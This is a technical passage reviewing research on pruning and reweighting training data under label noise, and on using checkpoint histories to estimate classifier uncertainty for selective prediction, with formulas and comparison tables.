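The original result came from a software bug. When the researchers tried to load the network saved at step 0, the software treated the 0 as a missing step number and loaded the latest saved network instead. The "untrained" scores therefore came from trained networks, and their useful information came from training. By Kirsch's count, one of the paper's six contributions failed, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

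Another of their experiments partly reconciles pruning with cleaning. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained on a window containing 40% of them. Accuracy rose as they moved the window towards harder images, but the best window left out the hardest 500 or so. After they randomized 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the hardest images.

Accuracy also dropped sharply when too much data was pruned. Paul and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring examples no longer cover the variety in the test data and may leave out whole subgroups. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, cite evidence that random selection beats most scores when 30% or less of the data remains. They argue this is a basic limitation of methods that rank examples by a score.

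### The noise rate decides what is at the end of the ranking

The advice to keep hard examples and the advice to remove them are often about different examples at the same end of the ranking. Suppose a ranking of 50,000 examples puts every mislabelled one last. The table shows what the last 5,000 would contain.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled, of the last 5,000 | Hard but correct, of the last 5,000 |
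|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10% or more | 5,000 | 0 |

If 1% of labels are wrong, deleting these examples removes nine hard but correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one. If 10% are wrong, it removes only mislabelled examples. Real rankings are less tidy, and some mislabelled examples are learned early, but the pattern explains why late-learned examples can be the most useful in a clean dataset and the most harmful in a noisy one.

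Experiments on noisy data fit this explanation. *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise* found that several methods that prefer hard examples selected subsets with a higher share of wrong labels than the original datasets. A pruning method can avoid this by accounting for noise. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), a score that combines difficulty with uncertainty selected only 116 of the 10,000 mislabelled examples in CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise.

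Which examples to keep also depends on the amount of data, even when every label is correct. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a simple linear classifier and found that it is better to keep the hard examples when data is abundant and the easy ones when it is scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, while hard ones determine its exact position. With too few examples, the classifier never learns the rough position. The researchers saw the same switch in an 18-layer network trained on parts of CIFAR-10. They suspect that earlier pruning studies missed it because they started with large datasets.

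Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proved a much stronger version for P examples with N measurements each. If P is far larger than N, every label is correct and the difficulty score is perfect, the best choice is to keep only about 2N examples close to the boundary. The error is then about

0.23 × N/P,

whereas with all the data it falls only with the square root of N/P. For 40,000 examples with 40 measurements each, the formulas give an error of about 0.76% with all the data and 0.02% with the best 80 examples. The best examples are not the very closest to the boundary, although keeping the closest ones is nearly as good, with 0.27 in place of 0.23.

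When P is far smaller than N and the score measures difficulty perfectly, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of the examples. If the score is only weakly related to true difficulty, it is best to keep them all. These results assume a linear classifier trained with squared error, so they don't justify deleting all but a few hundred images. They do show that hard examples can be worth more than many easy ones, under conditions that a noisy dataset violates.

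*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds wrong labels to a similar model. The labels come from a boundary that points in a slightly wrong direction, so the errors are concentrated near the true boundary, where the hard examples are. When data is abundant and the score is reliable, the best way to select a fixed share of the data is to keep the hard examples if the labels are right, and the easy ones if the labels come from the wrong boundary.

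That result comes from comparing ways of selecting the same number of examples, so it does not show that selecting examples beats training on the full dataset. In simulations of all four combinations of good or poor labels and much or little data, keeping just the hard examples beat using the full dataset only when labels were good and data was plentiful.

Together, these results suggest different defaults for different datasets:

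| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Few wrong labels** | Remove easy examples if training is too slow, and review the hardest | Keep everything, and review the hardest |
| **Many wrong labels** | Remove the most suspicious examples, or correct them if review is affordable | Correct labels where possible, since each removal is more costly |

A practitioner can tell which row applies by checking a random sample of labels, and which column applies by training on half the data. If accuracy hardly falls, there is probably enough data to remove some.

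### The reverse pattern in adversarial training

The purpose of training also affects which examples are useful. An image classifier can fail when someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial training protects against this by altering every training image to raise its loss, then training the network to predict the given label anyway. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measured how reliably a network learns each example under such changes:

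stability = share of epochs with a correct prediction on the altered image.

The researchers removed the least stable examples first and retrained the networks. Accuracy on altered test images fell by less than one percentage point when they removed 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced this accuracy quickly. On CIFAR-10, removing some of the least stable examples gave better protection against altered images than training on the full dataset.

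In ordinary training, by contrast, training on the less stable half of CIFAR-10 produced a more accurate network than training on the stable half. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that removing unstable examples lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and do not recommend it as a method.

Few of these examples have wrong labels, but many are ambiguous, and even a person may not recognise them after the alteration. Training the network to give an unrecognisable image its original label is a little like training it on a wrong label. Adversarial training may therefore turn some hard examples into noisy ones, which would explain why the usual advice reverses.

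Giving such examples more weight can also produce misleading results. GAIRAT, which does this, classified 59.5% of test images correctly under a common attack, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial training. But under a stronger attack, its accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

### Showing easy examples first

Instead of removing hard examples, a program can postpone them, which is called curriculum learning. Wu and colleagues tested this by training over 25,000 networks. They ranked images by how often networks not trained on them predicted their labels correctly. Each of 180 schedules set how much of the data to use at the start and how quickly to add the rest. They tried every schedule with easy images first, with hard images first and in random order.

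With clean labels and 100 epochs of training, no order gave a statistically significant improvement on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Some schedules looked better than the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually look good by chance. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared them with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs.

Showing easy images first helped when training lasted only one or five epochs. It also helped on CIFAR-100 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized, and on Food-101N, whose label errors arose naturally. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never reached the images with randomized labels. In those cases the benefit came from leaving out the wrong labels, and removing them directly would be simpler.

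### Learning the weights during training

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each contributes to the loss. *LiLAW* calculates the weight from two numbers, the probability p of the given label and the highest probability m of any class:

w = σ(αp − m) + σ(m − βp) + exp(−(δp − m)²/2),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first term is largest when the network confidently agrees with the label, and the second when it confidently prefers another class. The third covers cases in between. After each training batch, the method adjusts α, β and δ using a batch of held-out examples, whose labels may also contain errors.

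This does not necessarily give suspicious examples less weight. Suppose α is 10, δ is 6 and β is 2. An easy image with p = m = 0.95 gets a weight of 1.28, while a probable error with p = 0.02 and m = 0.97 gets 1.73 because its second and third terms are larger. The accompanying proof shows that the first two terms separate correct from wrong labels under certain kinds of noise, but in opposite directions, so examples with either kind of label can get the higher total weight.

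The gains in accuracy are mostly modest and grow with the noise. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.6%, while without added noise it stayed at about 80.8%. With 50% noise, accuracy rose on each of ten collections of medical images, typically by two or three points, though on one collection of tissue images it rose from 31.8% to 52.2%. On Clothing1M, reweighting raised accuracy by 2.2 points to 71.4%.

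The CIFAR-100 and medical experiments compare reweighting with ordinary training, not with removing the suspected examples, so they do not show whether reweighting or removal works better. Reweighting is easier to reverse because the data stays intact. However, it requires an extra pass over a held-out batch after every update, and in the CIFAR-100 experiments it also required setting aside 15% of the training images.

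### Checking what happens to rare groups

Removing examples can shrink a rare group without visibly changing overall accuracy. Suppose a program deletes 1,000 of 50,000 images (2%), including 40 of the 100 that show hairless cats. If hairless cats make up 0.2% of the test images and the network's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Two ordinary training runs could easily differ by more than that.

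Before deleting anything, a practitioner can make these checks:

1. Compare the share of images flagged in each class and each known group with the share flagged overall.
2. Look at a random sample of the flagged images from any group that would lose far more than average. The group may really contain more wrong labels, and only the images can settle that.
3. Train several networks on the cleaned data and several on the full data, then compare their accuracy for each group separately.
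4. Repeat the comparison after removing the same number of images at random from each group. This separates the effect of having fewer images from the effect of losing the hard ones.

The test labels also need checking, because a network trained on cleaned data may look worse if the test set contains the same kind of error. If a group has only 20 test images, each one changes the measured accuracy by five points, so the third check can detect only a large drop. For groups this small, it is safer for a person to review every flagged image and delete only those whose labels are clearly wrong and cannot be corrected.

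The cluster check for mislabelled subgroups can also reveal a rare group among the flagged images, even if nobody has recorded which images belong to it. For example, finding a cluster of correctly labelled hairless cats is a reason to keep all of those images and collect more like them.

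## Estimating uncertainty on new inputs from the training history

A trained network will misclassify some of the unlabelled images it is given. In *selective prediction*, it answers only when a score suggests its answer is right, and passes the other images to a person or another system. The share of inputs it answers is its *coverage*. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly. If it doesn't answer on the 200 scans with the worst scores, and 80 of its 100 errors are among them, its coverage is 80% and its accuracy on the other 800 scans is 97.5%.

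Learning time can't provide an uncertainty score for a new image, because the image has no given label. The network has also never trained on the image, so no update pushes its prediction towards a particular answer. However, anyone who saved checkpoints during training can run the image through each one and compare the predictions with the final network's. Steady agreement shows only that the network was consistent, and its answer may still be wrong, whereas steady disagreement with a training example's given label suggests that the label is wrong.

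### Checkpoints that disagree with the final prediction

Let fₜ(x) be the class that checkpoint t predicts for a new image x, and let T be the last checkpoint. The disagreement at checkpoint t is

aₜ = 0 if fₜ(x) = f_T(x), and 1 otherwise.

The closest counterpart to learning time is the last checkpoint at which aₜ is 1, because the prediction never changes after that. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tried this score but found that it depended too much on chance. They got better results from an average over all the disagreements:

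s = Σ vₜaₜ / Σ aₜ, with vₜ = 1 − (t/T)^0.05.

The weight vₜ shrinks during training, so late disagreements lower the average, and a low value is suspicious. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, replaces the average with a sum in which late disagreements count more:

g = Σ (t/T)ᵏ aₜ.

Here a high value suggests that the prediction may be wrong. Values of k between 1 and 3 worked best. The table gives the results of both formulas for four invented images, using ten checkpoints and k = 2 for the sum. The final network classifies all four as "cat".

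| New image | Checkpoints that disagree | Average (low is suspicious) | Sum (high is suspicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in plain view | 1 | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| Blurred cat | 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 | 0.051 | 1.51 |
| Cat at an odd angle | 9 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Cat-like dog | none | none, so accepted | 0 |

The average makes the cat at an odd angle look more suspicious than the blurred cat, although the blurred cat's prediction changed at the same late checkpoint and at four others. This happens because each early disagreement raises the average. The sum avoids this problem because another disagreement can only increase it.

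Neither formula flags the cat-like dog. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can settle on the wrong class, and that some correct predictions never settle. Wrong labels in the training data could cause predictions to settle on the wrong class. If a network has learned from mislabelled examples that airplanes over the sea are ships, every checkpoint may classify a new picture of one as a ship.

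The theoretical argument for these scores is weak. It uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the share of training examples whose prediction at a given checkpoint disagrees with their final prediction. But if 2% disagree, the bound is 0.02/0.98, or about 2.04%, which adds no information. The bound also doesn't give the probability that a new prediction is right. The measurements are more convincing, because disagreement faded for correctly classified test images much as it did for training images, but stayed high for much longer for misclassified ones.

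### Accuracy at the same coverage

The simplest alternative is softmax confidence, the final network's highest class probability. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the image through the network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. In the 2022 experiments, a 16-layer network misclassified 6.07% of all CIFAR-10 test images. At 90% coverage, its error rate was 1.83% with the average disagreement score, 2.78% with softmax confidence and 2.87% with dropout. Self-adaptive training, which changes the loss so that the network learns when to abstain, had an error rate of 1.90%.

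The 2025 thesis adds a comparison with deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. The next table gives the accuracy of 18-layer networks when they classify only 80% of the test images. The last column uses the disagreement score averaged over all the ensemble's members.

| Dataset | Answering everything | Softmax | Checkpoints | Ensemble | Ensemble and checkpoints |
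|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Food-101 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.6% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |

Checkpoints beat softmax confidence on all four datasets, nearly match the ensemble on three, and slightly beat it on the fourth. But the comparison leaves out one of the main benefits of ensembles, which is that they usually predict more accurately. Rabanser matched all the methods to the same accuracy at full coverage to compare only how well they rank predictions. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020), combining five networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.4% to 80.3%.

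The advantage over softmax confidence also depends on the experiment. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, it was almost one percentage point in 2022 but only 0.1 points in 2025, when the network and training schedule were different.

The score requires only a distance between predictions, so it also works when the output is a number instead of a class. For house prices, aₜ is the absolute difference between the price predicted at checkpoint t and the final predicted price. On three regression datasets, this score did about as well as an ensemble's variance, and better when the model answered only a small share of the inputs.

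### Using earlier snapshots for confident predictions

Counting disagreements ignores how confident each checkpoint was. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, found that an earlier checkpoint's confidence can separate right predictions from wrong ones better than the final network's. They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs. On the 5,000 validation images where the final network was most confident, the confidence scores from around epoch 130 separated them best, and the final network's scores were among the worst. On the 5,000 images where the final network was least confident, its own scores were best.

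Their explanation is that the network learns the easy images early, and later updates, which mostly fit the hard ones, disturb its confidence in the easy ones. That would make the final softmax values less reliable for the images where they are highest.

To compare rankings at every coverage at once, Geifman and colleagues average the error rate over all coverages. They then subtract the lowest average that any ranking of the same predictions could achieve. For a classifier with error rate r, this minimum is approximately

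r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

which is 0.005 when r is 0.10. The difference is the *excess* error, and it is zero if every wrong prediction ranks below every right one.

Their first algorithm looks for the best snapshot for each level of confidence:

1. Take the least confident third of a set of labelled validation images.
2. Find the snapshot whose confidence gives the lowest excess error on them, and save it with a cut-off.
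3. Remove these images and repeat with the rest, using the chosen snapshot to decide which are now least confident.
4. Compare a new image with the cut-offs in order, and use the snapshot for the first group it falls into.

The second algorithm is much simpler and needs no labelled validation images. It averages the confidence in the final prediction ŷ over k snapshots,

κ(x) = (1/k) Σ pᵢ(ŷ),

where pᵢ(ŷ) is the probability that snapshot i gives to ŷ, and the snapshots are evenly spaced over the last 60% of training. This is mean confidence with the final prediction in place of the given label and the early epochs left out.

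With 30 snapshots, the average reduced the excess error of softmax confidence by 22% on CIFAR-100, 11% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The more elaborate algorithm achieved similar reductions of 18%, 9%, 6% and 2%, so the simple average seems the better choice. Ensembles had a lower excess error than averaged snapshots on all four datasets. Averaging snapshots within each member of the ensemble reduced the ensemble's excess error by a further 2% to 12%.

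### Training confidence to follow the history

Moon and colleagues use the history during training, so that the finished network needs only one pass per image. They record cᵢ, the share of times so far that the network has correctly predicted training example i. They then add a *correctness ranking loss* for pairs of examples:

L = max(0, |cᵢ − cⱼ| − sign(cᵢ − cⱼ)(κᵢ − κⱼ)),

where κ is the network's current confidence, usually its highest class probability. Suppose the network has been right about one image 90% of the time and about another 50% of the time. Its confidence in the first should then be at least 0.4 higher. If the two values are 0.95 and 0.85, the gap is only 0.1 and the loss is 0.3. If they are 0.95 and 0.55, the loss is zero. To keep the cost low, the method compares each image in a batch only with its neighbours.

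The table gives the excess error, multiplied by 1,000, for three types of network. Lower is better.

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Ten snapshots | Dropout | Ranking loss | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5.10 | 5.30 | 4.72 | 4.83 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 7.34 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 4.21 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 3.82 | 4.04 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 38.61 | 37.09 | 37.85 | 34.84 | 29.16 |
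| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 46.50 | 40.88 | 38.53 | 36.90 | 30.72 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 38.63 | 36.04 | 34.97 | 32.57 | 26.70 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 5.24 | 3.98 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 7.38 | 3.89 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 3.91 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 7.05 | 3.98 | 4.59 | 3.89 | 4.55 |

Among the methods that train a single network, the ranking loss did best in seven of the nine rows. The ensemble clearly beat the ranking loss on both CIFAR datasets, but the ranking loss was slightly better on SVHN with all three networks. Whether snapshots helped depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten of them reduced ResNet-110's excess error by about a third but made the ranking slightly worse for the other two networks.

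The ranking loss could cause problems when many training labels are wrong. A clear picture of a dog labelled "cat" has a low cᵢ because the network keeps predicting "dog". The loss then pushes the network to be less confident about this picture, and perhaps about other clear pictures of dogs. Cleaning the labels first would reduce this risk.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Training runs | Networks to store | Passes per new input |
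|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout, as Moon and colleagues used it | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Checkpoint disagreement or averaged snapshots | 1 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Using checkpoints takes less training time than an ensemble, but evaluating each new input can take as much compute or more. Rabanser found that ten checkpoints were enough for a system that declines at most 30% to 50% of its inputs, while 25 to 50 worked better over the full range of coverages. Storing 50 checkpoints of a network with 11 million weights takes about 2.2 gigabytes.

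The choice also depends on whether checkpoints exist for the model in use. If they do, disagreement scores need no retraining; otherwise, every training-history method in the table requires a new run. A new run with the ranking loss may be worthwhile for a system that will answer millions of queries, because each query then needs only one pass.

Extra training runs can also weaken privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data, and each additional run on the same data uses up more of that limit. Using checkpoints from a single private run requires no further access to the data. In the thesis, the checkpoint method gave the most competitive results under differential privacy and did especially well under strict limits.

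### Choosing which images to label

Uncertainty scores can also help decide which unlabelled images to pay someone to label, a task known as active learning. Recording the training history of a million unlabelled images over 200 epochs would take 200 million extra passes through the network. *TiDAL* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a small additional module to predict each image's history.

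For each labelled training image, the module learns to reproduce the class probabilities averaged over the epochs so far,

p̄ = (1/t) Σ pᵢ,

from the network's internal representations of the image. It then predicts this average for unlabelled images. The method selects those whose predicted average has a high entropy or a small margin,

M = p̄(ŷ) − max p̄(c) over all c ≠ ŷ,

where ŷ is again the network's own prediction. Suppose the final network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for each of two images. If the module predicts averages of 0.85 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog" for one image, its margin is 0.75. If it predicts 0.50 and 0.40 for the other, the margin is 0.10, so a person should label that image first.

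On CIFAR-10 test images, the predicted averages were much closer to the real ones than the final probabilities were. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selecting images by predicted history produced more accurate classifiers than applying the same formulas to the final probabilities, although on CIFAR-100 selecting by the margin of the final probabilities was briefly better in the early rounds. The method also usually beat other active-learning methods, but each comparison used only three runs. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, a method that predicts each image's loss did better than the margin version of this method.

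A serious weakness, which Kye and colleagues acknowledge, is that if the network is confidently wrong about an image throughout training, the predicted uncertainty is low and nobody labels the image, even though its correct label could be especially useful. The module also relies on the network's representation of each image, so a dog whose representation resembles that of an easy cat will probably get the predicted history of an easy cat.

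### Which kind of uncertainty the scores track

Rabanser argues that checkpoint disagreement captures both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous examples, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Ambiguous examples produce conflicting updates from one batch to the next, so the network's predictions keep changing. A lack of data leaves several models plausible, and Rabanser treats the checkpoints as samples of those models.

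There is better evidence that the disagreement score detects ambiguity. In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to separate two clouds of points. As the clouds moved closer together, its decision boundary began to jump between updates, and the disagreement score flagged a growing region where the classes overlapped. Softmax confidence stayed high in much of that region. However, the disagreement score misses uncertainty that stays constant across checkpoints. If every checkpoint gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, there is no disagreement, but softmax confidence is low.

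Treating checkpoints as samples of plausible models is harder to defend. They all come from one run, so they are mostly variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach different ones. Late checkpoints can be almost identical when the network is very large or the schedule lowers the learning rate sharply, which weakens the signal further. Rabanser suggests saving more checkpoints, restarting training with the data in a different order or adding a few ensemble members. The gains from combining checkpoints with ensembles suggest that each provides some information the other lacks.

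### Turning a score into a probability

A disagreement sum of 1.51 is not a probability, and it would change with the number of checkpoints or the value of k. Converting scores to probabilities requires comparing them with results on labelled examples. If 990 of 1,000 held-out images with a score near zero are classified correctly, a similar new image with a score near zero has about a 99% chance of being classified correctly. Isotonic regression, which Rabanser recommends, estimates this probability for the whole range of scores by fitting a curve that never rises as the score increases.

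A method that ranks predictions well can still need calibration. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the ranking loss had the lowest excess error of any single-network method, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 13.9 percentage points on average. The difference was 19.8 points with ordinary training, 7.4 with ten snapshots and 3.4 with dropout. Snapshots can still have an advantage after calibration. Geifman and colleagues calibrated both softmax confidence and its snapshot average on CIFAR-100, and the average had a 20% lower log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

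For numerical predictions, a range may be more useful than a probability. *Deep Confidence* (2018) combines snapshots from one training run with conformal prediction, for early drug discovery. Conformal prediction measures the errors on held-out examples and makes the ranges wide enough to cover, say, 80% of them. The ranges contained the true value about as often as intended and were narrower than those from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The 80% rate is guaranteed only on average over inputs like the held-out ones, so it may not hold for every type of molecule, or for molecules unlike any in the dataset.

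### Inputs unlike the training data

A network trained only on cats and dogs can only classify a ship as one or the other. If every checkpoint classifies it as a cat, the disagreement score is zero. Rabanser tested networks trained on CIFAR images with photographs of house numbers and with images altered to make the network misclassify them. The scores helped to separate both from ordinary test images, but Rabanser describes the results as preliminary in the thesis.

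Moon and colleagues tested the ranking loss by setting a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measuring how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. With a ResNet-110 trained on house numbers, the threshold accepted 30% of Tiny-ImageNet pictures after ordinary training, but only 6% with the ranking loss. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 66% to 53%, which is still far too high for a safety check. A detector designed to spot unfamiliar images, which compares an image's internal representation with those of the training classes, accepted only 8% to 9% in the CIFAR-10 test, with or without the ranking loss.

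### Repeated runs and unequal effects

In the thesis, the checkpoint method's accuracy at a given coverage had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points over five runs. Its average performance is therefore stable, but two runs with equal accuracy could still decline different images. Someone who relies on the score for individual decisions can check this by training twice and comparing which inputs each run declines.

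Selective classifiers also abstain disproportionately often on inputs from minority groups, according to earlier research cited by Rabanser and colleagues. For example, a medical system with 80% coverage overall might answer for 85% of patients in a large group but only 40% in a small one, whose members would then wait longer for a diagnosis. Measuring coverage and accuracy separately for each group would reveal such gaps.
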